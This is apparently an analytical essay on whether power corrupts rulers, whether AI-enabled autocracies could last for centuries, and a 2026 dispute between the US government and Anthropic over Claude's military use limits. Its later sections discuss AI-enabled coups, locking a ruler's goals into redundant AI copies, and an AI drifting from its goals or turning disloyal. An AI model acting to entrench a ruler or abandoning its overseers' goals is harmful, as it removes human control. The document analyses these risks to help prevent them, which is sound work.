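If the struggle for power favours dangerous people but holding power does not change them, a ruler who fought his way to the top would be dangerous from the first day and need not get worse. By the same reasoning, a ruler chosen by lottery would probably be about as decent as his neighbours.

Impunity would also explain the bribes. The mayor may always have wanted the money but feared the city auditor until he gained the right to appoint the auditor. Most people have wishes they never act on because the police, an employer or a spouse would object. A ruler without such restraints could do far more harm out of spite, or good out of generosity, than an ordinary person could, so rulers whom nobody could remove would differ enormously from one another.

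Or the mayor may take bribes out of fear, because he needs the money to pay off a police chief who is threatening to ruin him. Rulers who expect to be killed if they lose office have reasons to spy, jail and kill that secure rulers don't. If fear causes most of the harm, a ruler whom nobody could remove should behave better, as Herd hopes.

These explanations are compatible, and one dictator may illustrate all of them. Separating them properly would require giving absolute power to randomly chosen people, following them for decades and varying how easily they could lose it. Nobody can do that, so the evidence comes from histories in which several causes act at once and from experiments that give people very little power.

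### Acton's quarrel with Creighton

The most famous sentence on the subject comes from a dispute about how to write history. Lord Acton, an English Catholic historian, wrote a critical review of Mandell Creighton's history of the papacy for a journal that Creighton edited. First Things' *Power and corruption* recounts that Creighton printed the review but objected in private. In his reply of 5 April 1887, part of the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, Acton complained that Creighton had treated the medieval papacy as tolerant and enlightened, although its popes had founded the Inquisition.

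Acton understood Creighton to want historians to presume that popes and kings had done no wrong. Acton wanted them to presume the opposite, and to do so more strongly the more power a person had held, because "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." He went on to write that "Great men are almost always bad men," even when they have only influence, and that authority makes them worse still. He therefore believed both that bad people are more likely to become powerful and that power corrupts them. But he was proposing a rule for judging dead rulers whom no court had tried, and his evidence was a handful of crimes, such as a report that Elizabeth I had asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots.

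Butterfield pointed out in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931) that Acton's remark could excuse a ruler as easily as condemn him. Butterfield's example was Napoleon, whom no government, law or fear of disapproval restrained. He wrote that nobody knows whether the king of Prussia, or any of us, would have been more moderate with the same freedom. This is the impunity explanation, and it makes Napoleon's situation seem more unusual than Napoleon himself.

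### Counting the dead

R. J. Rummel, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, tried to measure the connection between power and mass killing. In *20th Century Democide*, he rewrote Acton's sentence as "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely". He estimated, in a passage quoted in First Things' *Democide*, that governments killed almost 170 million unarmed people between 1900 and 1987, and that the number could conceivably be nearly 360 million. He found that the governments responsible were undemocratic.

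Rummel's explanation is closer to impunity than to corruption. He argued that the more power a government has, the more freely it can act on the whims of its elite. He also thought it would be far easier to promote human rights and democratic freedom than to change the psychology of rulers. Promoting them makes sense under most of the explanations, since a free press and an independent court would restrain a ruler whether he became cruel in office or was already cruel when he took power.

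Rummel's figures are much less reliable than his slogan suggests. *Death by Government* (Rummel 1994) attributed 1,072,000 murders to Tito's Yugoslavia. *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (Dulić 2004) found that this estimate rested largely on hearsay and on claims by highly biased authors. Removing the Yugoslav figure entirely would lower the world total by only 0.6 per cent, but *A Reply to Rummel* (Dulić 2004) argued that the fault lay in how Rummel used his sources, so other countries' figures may have the same problem.

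Rummel's judgement about Mao's famine matters far more. He originally left out most of the famine deaths because he thought Mao had not intended them. In 2005 he changed his mind and roughly doubled his figure for communist China to 73 million, according to *The 20th century's Bloodiest “Megamurderers” according to Prof. R.J. Rummel* (2018). This change added more than a fifth to his original world total.

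The general pattern would hold even if Rummel's totals needed large corrections, because the worst killings of the twentieth century took place under governments that few people could check. But many of those governments came to power through civil war or revolution, which favour ruthless leaders and leave them with real enemies. Most dictatorships have also killed far fewer people. Rummel's totals therefore show that unchecked power is dangerous, but not what it does to the person who holds it.

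### When one man replaces the party

Comparing dictatorships gives more direct evidence. Some dictators share power with a party or a group of generals, while "personalist" dictators decide for themselves who gets promoted, who commands the secret police and who goes to prison. *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2020) measured how personalist each regime had become and found that repression increased as one person gained more control.

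The share of dictatorships under personalist rule had nearly doubled by 2010, to 40 per cent, according to a summary by CNAS (2021), an American research institute.

Personal rule also seems to lower people's incomes. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compares economic growth in autocracies and democracies, using many definitions of autocracy. Whenever autocracies grew more slowly, the gap came mainly from personalist regimes. Dictatorships with stronger institutions did about as well as democracies. So it matters a good deal whether anyone can refuse the ruler, even in a country without free elections.

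Impunity would explain these results, since a dictator who has dismissed his strongest colleagues no longer has to worry about their objections. Fear would also explain them. According to Democracy Digest's *The new dictators*, three of the same researchers argue that personalist rulers dismantle institutions and push aside competent people because they feel threatened. A dictator who has jailed every possible successor may be less safe than a party leader, despite having more power. The party leader can sometimes retire comfortably after losing a vote, but the dictator cannot expect the next ruler to treat him that well.

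Personalist rulers have great power but are also very insecure. An AI-controlled army might give a ruler the power without the insecurity, so personalist rule is an imperfect guide to how a ruler whom nobody can remove would behave.

### Whether it matters who rules

If absolute power made everyone equally bad, replacing one absolute ruler with another would change little. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, partly test this idea by asking whether a change of leader affects economic growth. Leaders often fall because the economy is already in trouble, so Jones and Olken looked at 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They left out assassinations, which may have political or economic causes.

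Growth changed more around these leaders' deaths than at other times in the same countries. Jones and Olken estimate that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. Over 20 years, that would make an economy about a third larger. They found the effect in autocracies, especially those without parties or legislatures to contest the ruler's decisions. They found no effect in democracies, but few of the deaths occurred there, so they might have missed a small one.

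Leaders therefore still seem to differ when they hold great power, and their differences perhaps matter more because of it. This fits explanations based on impunity and selection better than a simple theory that power corrupts. But economic growth is a poor measure of character, since a cruel ruler may manage an economy better than a kind one. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars or civil wars after leaders' deaths, although these events are so rare that the study could easily have missed a change.

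A successor is also newer to the job than the leader who died. Jones and Olken wrote in a 2004 draft of *Do Leaders Matter?* that growth appeared to improve after autocrats died. If it did, long-serving autocrats may have become worse leaders over time. They left this claim out of the abstract of the 2005 version, so it deserves little weight.

### Years in office

In *The Dictator Effect* (2015), the economic historians Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden linked longer rule by dictators to slower growth and weaker institutions. This is what we would expect if power corrupts, but rulers who last for decades are an unusual group, so the link may partly reflect which leaders stay in power.

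Suppose that 100 people come to power and half of them are ruthless. Each year a decent ruler has a 10 per cent chance of leaving office, perhaps because he allows a fair election, and a ruthless one has a 3 per cent chance. After 20 years, the number still in office would be:

Decent: 50 × 0.9^20 = 6

Ruthless: 50 × 0.97^20 = 27

More than 80 per cent of the survivors would be ruthless. A historian who compared new rulers with those who had ruled for 20 years might conclude that power corrupts, even though no ruler in the example had changed.

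A ruler can also behave worse over the years while his character stays the same. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, presents a mathematical model of how this could happen. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but gives him more to lose if he falls, because his victims would want revenge. He therefore appoints people for their loyalty instead of their competence. They give him bad advice or none, so he makes disastrous decisions, such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union, and then has even more reason to be afraid.

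A ruler who knew that nobody could ever remove him would escape this cycle. The model therefore gives some support to Herd's optimism, but it describes a mechanism and doesn't measure how much real cruelty that mechanism causes. Stalin and Mao are hard to explain if fear causes nearly all of a ruler's cruelty, because Caplan judged them most secure while they were starving millions of people. They may have felt less secure than they were. If so, security would reduce cruelty only when the ruler believed he had it.

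### Leaders who changed and leaders who left

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan became prime minister of Turkey in 2003 with a reputation as a reformer. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* (2017) reports that he abolished the death penalty, strengthened freedom of speech and tried to end the conflict with the country's Kurdish minority. After corruption charges and mass protests in 2013, he imprisoned hundreds of police officers, prosecutors, journalists and generals, and his government blocked Twitter.

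All four explanations fit this story. Success may have changed him. He may have been authoritarian from the start, since in the 1990s he reportedly compared democracy to a tram that you leave when you reach your stop. He may have behaved well early on because he had to. Turkey's constitutional court came within one vote of banning his party in 2008. Or he may have reacted to real threats, including an attempted coup in 2016.

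Robert Mugabe is another common example of a liberator who became a tyrant, but if power changed him, it did so much faster than people usually say. He took office in Zimbabwe in 1980 promising reconciliation with the white minority, and from 1983 soldiers under his government killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland. The violent seizure of white-owned farms, for which he is now better known, began in 2000 after he lost a referendum. Another wave of violence came in 2008 after he lost the first round of an election. Fear of losing office explains the timing of the farm seizures and the 2008 violence better than a gradual decline in his character does.

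Some leaders have given up power willingly, which is admirable but only weak evidence that they used it gently. George Washington resigned as commander of a victorious army in 1783 and left the presidency in 1797 after two terms. Yet he kept almost complete power over more than 120 people he enslaved, and arranged to free them only in his will. Julius Nyerere stepped down as president of Tanzania in 1985, after more than 20 years. His government had moved millions of people into planned villages, many by force, and held opponents without trial.

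Writers usually choose Erdoğan as an example because he seemed to change and Washington because he left office, so a list of such leaders can't show how often either happens. To find out, a historian would need to list every leader who began with similar promises and powers, including the forgettable ones who governed tolerably and lost an election. Washington and Nyerere also expected to be safe in retirement, so we can learn little from their decisions about rulers who have wronged so many people that they are afraid to give up power.

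### Who seeks power and who wins it

Whether bad people are more likely to gain power depends on how they have to gain it. The economists Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked students in Bangalore to roll dice in private and paid them according to the scores they reported. Students who seemed to cheat were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues ran a similar study in Denmark, where there is little corruption, and found that the more honest students preferred public service. The difference suggests that government jobs attract dishonest people when they offer chances to take bribes.

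Other people can sometimes keep bullies from gaining power. Scientific American describes a study of an American sorority by the psychologist Dacher Keltner and his team, who found that members gossiped about domineering women. The women who gained influence tended to have good social skills and to look after the whole group. Members could limit a bully's influence because influence in a sorority depends on what the others think.

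An AI-enabled coup would weaken this kind of filter. A plotter with an obedient army would need to win over only a few people, so the many others who distrusted him would have less chance to stop him. People willing to attempt a coup would also probably be worse than average even before they gained power, as 80,000 Hours expects.

### Giving people power in a laboratory

Experiments can rule out selection because researchers assign power at random. In a classic 1972 experiment, David Kipnis had 28 business students each supervise workers they could not see. The workers were imaginary, so they could not have behaved better for one student than for another. Half of the students could raise pay, cut it or transfer workers, while the rest had to rely on persuasion.

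*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that students with these powers used persuasion alone in only 16 per cent of their attempts to influence workers. That is not very surprising, because the other students had no other methods. More interestingly, the students with these powers rated their workers lower and kept more distance from them. Only 35 per cent wanted to meet a worker for coffee, compared with 79 per cent of the other students, a difference of six people with 14 students in each group.

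MacLellan could find no published replication, so he ran a small one for his undergraduate thesis. His participants rarely used their powers, and he saw no clear difference between the two groups. The pilot recorded only 28 attempts at influence, far too few to refute Kipnis.

Samuel Bendahan and colleagues gave people power over real money in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2014). In their first study, of 478 participants, leaders decided what they and their followers would earn, and could increase their own pay by reducing the group's total. Leaders behaved worse when they had more followers and when they had more options. Scientific American reports that fewer than half of the leaders with little discretion kept extra money for themselves, compared with almost 90 per cent of those with more.

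The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. More honest people made fewer selfish decisions at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Leaders with both a lot of power and high testosterone behaved worst. This is some of the best experimental evidence that power corrupts people who start out well. But impunity could also explain the result, since the leaders may simply have learned that nobody would punish them.

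Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues used the same kind of game in *Does power corrupt the mind?* and analysed the choices of 149 student leaders. By default, each leader earned slightly more than a follower. Leaders could give up 50 cents to give each follower an extra euro, or take an extra €2.50 at a total cost of €3 to their followers. About half of the leaders could also take an extra €7.50 at a total cost of €9 to their followers.

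Of the leaders with three options, 25 per cent took extra money, compared with 51 per cent of those with four. The number of options could explain part of this increase, because someone choosing at random would take extra money a third of the time with three options and half the time with four. The extra option also no longer had a clear effect when Giurge and colleagues restored a dozen leaders whom they had excluded because their sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity. They suggest that leaders may behave less selfishly when they can tell who their followers are.

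Having three followers instead of one made no clear difference to how much leaders took. But when thinking about moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a suffering patient an overdose of painkillers, leaders with three followers relied less on general principles of justice and the common good. They scored 6.6 points lower than leaders with one follower, on a scale where the average was 39. This hints that having more followers changed how leaders thought, and didn't only give them more opportunity to take.

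Power over other people may also have different effects from control over one's own life. In a survey of 793 Polish adults, people who felt they had more power over others reported more verbal aggression, while those who felt more in control of their own lives reported less. Surveys of 445 American employees and 557 employees at different levels of their organisations gave similar results for exploiting others. These were all surveys, so aggressive people may simply have claimed more power. A ruler whom nobody could remove would have extreme power over others and extreme control over their own life, and it is unclear which would affect their behaviour more.

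### What hundreds of studies add up to

The largest attempt to combine this research is *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), an analysis of 432 manuscripts and 269,534 participants led by Tyler Sabey. It tests a 2003 theory that power makes people notice rewards and act freely, while a lack of power makes them notice threats and hold back. Sabey and his colleagues found good support for the theory. Power affected behaviour mostly through people's emotions, and it affected boldness more than caution. Wei and Jiao combined 154 studies in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (2024) and note that some findings contradict the theory.

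In an interview for *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business), Sabey said that power, like caffeine, magnifies what is already there in a person. Powerful people are more likely to help others and speak up, but also to take risks, act aggressively and sexually harass people. If he is right, the character of the person who gains power matters a great deal.

That claim is partly Sabey's interpretation, because evidence that power makes people bolder on average doesn't show that it makes kind people kinder and cruel people crueller. But other work supports it. Guinote (2017) reviewed the research in *How Power Affects People* and concluded that power makes people pursue their existing goals more intensely. MacLellan describes a 2001 experiment by Serena Chen and colleagues in which people divided work between themselves and an absent partner. When they had power, people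 who usually cared about others' needs took more of the work themselves, while people who thought of relationships as exchanges gave more of it to the partner.

If power magnifies good and bad traits alike, its average effect on kindness might be close to zero. In *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, Zhu, He and Sun (2024) combined 106 results from 14,871 people who had briefly been made to feel powerful or powerless, and found no significant overall effect. Powerful participants were 0.75 standard deviations more helpful than others when people could see what they did, and 0.37 less helpful when nobody could, though the uncertainty range for the second result includes no difference. Only 23 of the results came from studies that clearly specified whether the behaviour was visible.

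### Guesses, memories and small sums

Many of these experiments gave nobody any real power and bore little resemblance to a dictator's daily life. Researchers often ask people to write about a time when they had power over someone, a technique known as priming, and assume that the memory makes them feel powerful. In one study described in Scientific American, 66 people did this kind of exercise before sitting in front of an annoying fan. About two-thirds of those who had written about having power moved the fan, compared with fewer than a third of those who had written about being powerless.

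Participants may also guess what the researchers want. Someone who has just written a page about being the boss can probably tell that the next task is about power, and may act like a boss to be helpful. Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, argue that this problem affects much of the experimental research. They add that studies of real managers have a different weakness, which is that corrupt people may have sought those jobs. Combining hundreds of studies makes the average more precise but can't remove an error that many of them share.

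The Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971 is the best-known warning that power makes ordinary people cruel, and for decades people cited it as proof. Philip Zimbardo randomly chose students to act as guards, who soon began to abuse the students playing prisoners, and he stopped the experiment after six days. The historian Thibault Le Texier later found in the archives that Zimbardo's team had told the guards how to treat the prisoners, so some of the cruelty was obedience to the researchers.

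Bendahan and Giurge avoided much of this by having leaders make actual decisions about real money. However, Giurge's leaders could gain at most €7.50. People may be greedier over a small sum because it hardly seems to matter, or more generous because fairness costs them so little, so we can't infer from their choices what they would do with control of a country.

### What carries over to absolute power

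Like a ruler whom nobody can remove, the leaders in Giurge's laboratory experiment had nothing to fear from their followers, who could not punish them, overthrow them or even find out who they were. If most people misused power only because they felt threatened, these leaders should have had little reason to cheat. Yet 38 per cent of them took extra money at a greater cost to their followers. This is direct evidence, though on a tiny scale, that people who face no threat can still exploit others.

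The same experiment also gives some support to a more hopeful view. Another 38 per cent gave up some of their own pay to help their followers, for nothing in return. A ruler with unlimited wealth could afford to be far more generous than a student with €11, and would not need to take other people's money. Herd can reasonably argue that the experiments measure greed under scarcity, which his ruler would never face. But people want more from power than money. A ruler who wants obedience, revenge or religious conformity can get it only from other people, however rich he is.

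The historical evidence shows the size of the harm more clearly than its cause. Repression increases as dictators gain personal control, but those dictators were usually also afraid. A completely secure ruler might have no reason to purge his generals, which could prevent many deaths. But if he was doing something terrible for other motives, he would have no practical reason left to stop. Which effect matters more depends on the ruler, so security would probably widen the range of outcomes without reliably improving them.

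The evidence therefore counts against the claim that security would improve nearly everyone, though it doesn't refute the claim that it would improve some rulers. It doesn't support odds as high as Herd's 90 per cent or more. Those odds are especially doubtful for someone who had seized power, because coups favour ruthless people and security would then let such a ruler keep his worst habits.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether power corrupts leaders over a lifetime. Experiments usually last an hour or two, and the participants who lead then go back to ordinary lives where they answer to other people. Even real dictators have had to worry about foreign armies, illness and death, and none has yet spent 50 years with complete power, perfect safety and an adviser designed to please him.

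## Whether an AI-enabled autocracy would last

Most autocracies since the Second World War have fallen within a few decades, so anyone who expects an AI-enabled one to last for centuries has to explain why it wouldn't end in the usual ways.

### How autocracies have ended

An autocracy can outlive the autocrat. After assassins killed President Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same inner circle, took over and kept the same rules in place. In Iran in 1979, a new elite of clerics replaced the Shah and his advisers. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) classifies Egypt's case as a change of leader and Iran's as the end of a regime.

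One study identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median for military and personalist regimes was only 8. Monarchies were the most durable, with about a 2 per cent chance of falling in any year, compared with 13 per cent for military regimes.

Force, including coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions, ended more than 80 per cent of the personalist regimes that fell and more than 60 per cent of those run by a dominant party. Military regimes more often lost an election or changed the rules themselves. Nearly three-quarters of these peaceful endings led to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five of the forced ones.

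Good Authority's *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt* reports that the share of autocrats' exits due to revolts rose from 4 per cent to 12 per cent after the Cold War, and was one in four between 2010 and 2012.

When an autocratic regime falls, another often replaces it, as happened in more than half of the cases Geddes and colleagues studied. Unbroken periods without democracy therefore last longer than single regimes, with a median of 23 or 28 years depending on the data set. The Shah's government built Tehran's Evin prison, and the clerics who overthrew him used it for their own prisoners. An AI surveillance system could change hands in the same way. A country might then live under automated repression for generations even if none of its regimes lasted long.

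### The arithmetic of a century

If a regime has the same probability h of falling every year, its chance of surviving n years is:

(1 − h)^n

A median life of 14 years corresponds to a yearly risk of about 5 per cent. Lower risks make an enormous difference over long periods:

| Yearly chance of falling | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | almost zero |
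| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

A regime would have an even chance of lasting a century if its risk of falling each year were about 0.7 per cent, one-seventh of the historical figure. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, which would still not be permanent, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.07 per cent, one-seventieth of the historical figure.

Eliminating one or two dangers would not be enough to make an autocracy last. Protests and coups together ended about a third of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017. If AI had prevented all of these endings and changed nothing else, a 5 per cent yearly risk of falling would have dropped to 3.4 per cent, and the chance of lasting a century would have risen from 0.6 to only 3 per cent. To cut the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, AI would have to eliminate 98 per cent of the original risk, including dangers that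 nobody has foreseen.

The constant rate is a simplification, because no real regime faces the same risk every year. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, gathered data on more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies. They note that regimes are typically more fragile when young. Breakdowns also come in waves. About 20 per cent of regimes broke down in 1848, compared with 1 to 5 per cent in any year between 1880 and the First World War. A government that has been stable for 30 years may therefore just have ruled during a calm period.

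Regimes also differ in stability, which makes long survival more likely than the average risk of collapse implies. Suppose half of all new regimes have a 10 per cent chance of falling each year and the other half have a 1 per cent chance. The average is 5.5 per cent, and at that constant rate about one regime in 300 would last a century. In the mixed group, 18 per cent would, nearly all of them from the more stable half. Some real regimes have lasted even longer. The Tokugawa shoguns governed Japan from 1615, the date Djuve and colleagues use, until 1868. A regime that is already unusually stable would therefore need much less help from AI to last than the average dictatorship would.

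### Strikes, revolts and rivals

In late 1978, striking Iranian oil workers cut off most of the Shah's export income, which helped bring him down. If machines had run the oil fields, the workers would have had much less power over him. 80,000 Hours describes a more general case, in which a government gets most of its revenue from AI companies and no longer has a financial reason to keep its citizens productive.

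Rulers who rely on oil revenue instead of taxes are already in a similar position. Several Gulf monarchies have survived for generations, but the Shah of Iran and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya were overthrown despite their oil revenue. Partial automation could even help strikers. If machines do nine-tenths of the work at a power station, the few remaining engineers can still shut it down, and they have fewer colleagues to persuade. However, the ruler also has fewer people to bribe or threaten.

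*The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* finds that protest campaigns can bring down regimes, but usually only if the military permits it. Reliable robot soldiers could deprive a revolt of the army's help, though no government can rely on such machines alone yet.

AI might also make negotiated endings rarer. Rulers negotiate when they doubt they can win, and many have good reason to fear losing power. Among the personalist dictators whom Geddes and colleagues studied, 69 per cent faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37 per cent of dominant-party leaders. A dictator who trusted AI to keep him in power would have little reason to take that risk. His trust in AI could therefore be enough to prevent the kind of ending that most often leads to democracy.

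Rivals inside the government are a harder problem. An AI that reads officials' messages might expose the secret sceptics Caplan wrote about, but removing every strong colleague doesn't necessarily make a ruler's regime last longer. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) found that personal rule makes military-led dictatorships more durable but party-led ones less durable. A party can give ambitious officials a reason to wait their turn. If one man controls everything through an AI system, rivals can replace him by taking control of the system, which might require only a few engineers and a bodyguard.

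### When the ruler dies

A dictator's death rarely brings down his regime. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* describes a study of all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87 per cent of cases, and five years later in 76 per cent. When autocrats left office in other ways, the figures were 43 and 32 per cent. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a coup or revolt often aims to remove the regime along with the ruler. But coups were also rare in the year of a natural death, probably because the remaining officials wanted to keep their privileges.

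Death also matters more as a ruler's other problems diminish. Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) reports that it is the main way personalist leaders leave office once they have ruled for 20 years.

An AI that solved the problem of succession would do little for most dictatorships today, but it would matter a great deal to a ruler who wanted the regime to last for centuries. In the study of 79 leaders' deaths, 22 per cent of highly personalised regimes collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6 per cent of those with stronger institutions. If a ruler died every 30 years and nothing else ever threatened the regime, the average risk of collapse would be about 0.8 per cent a year for a personalised regime and about 0.2 per cent for an institutionalised one. Both are too high for a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, which would require a risk of about 0.1 per cent a year.

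These figures also don't measure how much a new leader changes the regime. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power after Stalin died, so the study counts the regime as having survived his death. But Khrushchev released prisoners, and for them the change was enormous. A ruler who wanted his policies to last, as well as his party, would need successors who followed those policies much more closely than successors in any dictatorship have.

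### Foreign pressure and economic failure

Foreign governments can keep an autocracy in power or help to end it. Geddes and colleagues described Syria's regime as "falling as we write" in their 2014 paper. With Russian and Iranian help, Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until December 2024. By then both allies were dealing with other wars, and rebels took Damascus in less than two weeks.

International changes can affect many regimes at once. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, argue that the shift in Western powers' aims after the Cold War almost certainly helped make coups rarer. Military regimes made up 38 per cent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990, but their share later fell below 10 per cent.

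A country with a large lead in AI might be able to ignore this kind of pressure. 80,000 Hours suggests that it could watch other countries' technological progress and attack any that began to catch up. Most autocracies would be more vulnerable. The most advanced chips depend on Dutch machinery and on factories concentrated in Taiwan, so a dictator who bought his AI abroad would need foreigners to keep supplying replacement chips. An embargo would work slowly, since he could keep using the chips he had, but it could give other countries influence over a regime that no longer feared its own people.

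Economic trouble also endangers rulers. Djuve and colleagues found that regimes broke down more often when growth was slow, and that economic crises were linked to coups and uprisings, though not to reforms guided by the government. But Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) point out in an article on Vladimir Putin that rulers often survive such crises.

AI could make an autocracy much richer, but the historical pattern suggests that wealth alone would not make it permanent. In the data for 1946 to 2013, a tenfold rise in income per person was associated with roughly half the odds of a breakdown, and part of that link reflects other differences between rich and poor countries. Halving a 5 per cent annual risk of breakdown would still leave a regime with only an 8 per cent chance of lasting a century. A ruler who didn't need workers or soldiers might survive an economic slump more easily than past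 rulers did, but he would still have to pay for chips, electricity and the loyalty of the people who maintained the AI systems.

### Goals kept in software

In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in detail that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, could let an institution last far longer than any in history. They argue that with AGI it would be technically possible to preserve detailed descriptions of almost any values perfectly, and to build AI-based institutions that would competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

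Storing the values is the easier part. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of every digital bit in its AI's goals and compares them once a year. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong between checks, the majority will be wrong only when at least two copies fail:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03 per cent

With nine copies, the chance that five or more fail is about one in 80 million. The regime can then correct the bad copies and start again. A human party can't copy its members, and each generation of its officials grows up in different conditions. The Soviet leadership discovered too late what Gorbachev would do.

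Even if a regime preserves its founder's instructions exactly, people can still dispute what they mean, just as churches have disagreed for centuries about the same scriptures. If a dictator tells his AI to protect "the nation", and 300 years later half the population lives on Mars, later AI systems might disagree about whether the nation includes the people there. The regime could keep an unaltered copy of the original AI and restart it to settle such disputes, which would avoid the gradual drift in interpretation that comes from training new judges.

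Finnveden and colleagues mainly argue about what would be feasible and say much less about how likely it is. Their case for an institution that lasts millions of years also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. A dictator who controlled one country would start with much less power.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill argues more broadly that the effects of what people do now may not fade with time, even if humanity survives. Besides AI-run institutions, he discusses rulers who might live indefinitely, new beings whose designers choose their values, and space settlements that may be easy to defend. None of these requires a dictator, since a democracy could also make its mistakes permanent. If MacAskill is right, preventing autocracy would remove only some of the danger of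 lock-in.

### What could still go wrong for the ruler

The calculation with nine copies holds only if they fail independently, but copies of the same software have the same flaws. In July 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Someone who found a weakness in a regime's AI might turn every copy against the ruler at once, whereas nobody could bribe every soldier in a human army at the same time.

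The regime could repair such weaknesses only if somebody had the authority to change the software, and anyone who could repair the AI might also be able to change whom it obeys. If nobody could alter it, the first serious flaw would be permanent. The ruler could require five officials to approve every change, which would protect him against one traitor but not against all five acting together. After his death, those officials would have the means to take control of the system and a strong reason to suspect one another.

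The AI might not stay loyal. Its developers may have misunderstood its goals from the start, or its goals may change when it helps train its successor. Restoring an old copy would help only if someone noticed the change while the old copy could still defeat the changed AI. A disloyal AI would end the ruler's power but might not free anyone else.

The most general objection to the idea that such a regime would last is that events nobody planned for could bring it down. The Tokugawa shoguns kept Japan largely closed to foreigners for more than two centuries, but American steam warships arrived in 1853 and the regime fell 15 years later. A government designed to last a thousand years would have to survive every comparable shock. A world government might try to prevent surprises by banning most research, but it would then be less prepared for those that came from nature or secret laboratories.

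80,000 Hours estimates that a dictator who tried to entrench himself for the very long term would have about a 5 per cent chance of success, even if the technology made it possible. That figure can't be checked against history. But AI could affect enough of the ways autocracies usually end that a several-fold reduction in their yearly risk of ending is plausible, and century-long autocracies might then become fairly common. A fiftyfold reduction, which would make an autocracy very likely to last a century, is a much stronger claim because it requires machines that can replace nearly all human helpers, a solution to succession and software that stays secure, all at the same time.

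### Several autocracies at once

An autocracy doesn't have to rule the whole world to last. 80,000 Hours suggests that totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future by taking over one great power and entrenching itself there. Such a regime could oppress a large population indefinitely and influence global decisions, including how people govern space.

Several of these powers could coexist if none could conquer the others, because of nuclear weapons or because AI made defence easier than attack. Each might be more secure at home than if its neighbours were free, as Caplan argued. The governments could also help one another by returning exiles and sharing surveillance software.

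Suppose three such blocs divide the world, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of falling every year. The chance that all three last a century is 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one does is 75 per cent. Some of humanity is therefore much more likely to be trapped for a century than all of it. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, the chance that all three last a century rises to 74 per cent.

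The fall of one bloc would probably affect the others, however. The revolutions of 1848 and 1989 spread across borders, and the fall of one bloc could encourage people in the others. It could also give the remaining rulers a chance to conquer the country that had just freed itself.

Competition would make it harder for the blocs to stay the same. A world government could promote flatterers and ban research without falling behind anyone, but one of three rival blocs would need capable scientists and officers and would have to copy its rivals' best ideas. That might bring in people who questioned the regime. Still, a government can change its methods greatly without giving up power. The blocs could try to limit competition by treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missiles in 1972, but each would still have an incentive to develop better AI in secret.

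## Whether laws, courts and AI companies can prevent it

An AI-enabled autocracy would probably be much easier to prevent than to end, because courts, legislatures and companies still have independent power before a ruler takes over. But any check has to work even if the people it is meant to restrain already control the government or company it depends on. The main real-world test so far came in 2026, when the American government and Anthropic fought over how the military could use Claude, the company's AI model.

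### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, used a version for national security work. The terms for that version allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department did not regard these limits as a security risk at the time. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

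In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that surveillance law predated what AI could do. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might declare it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

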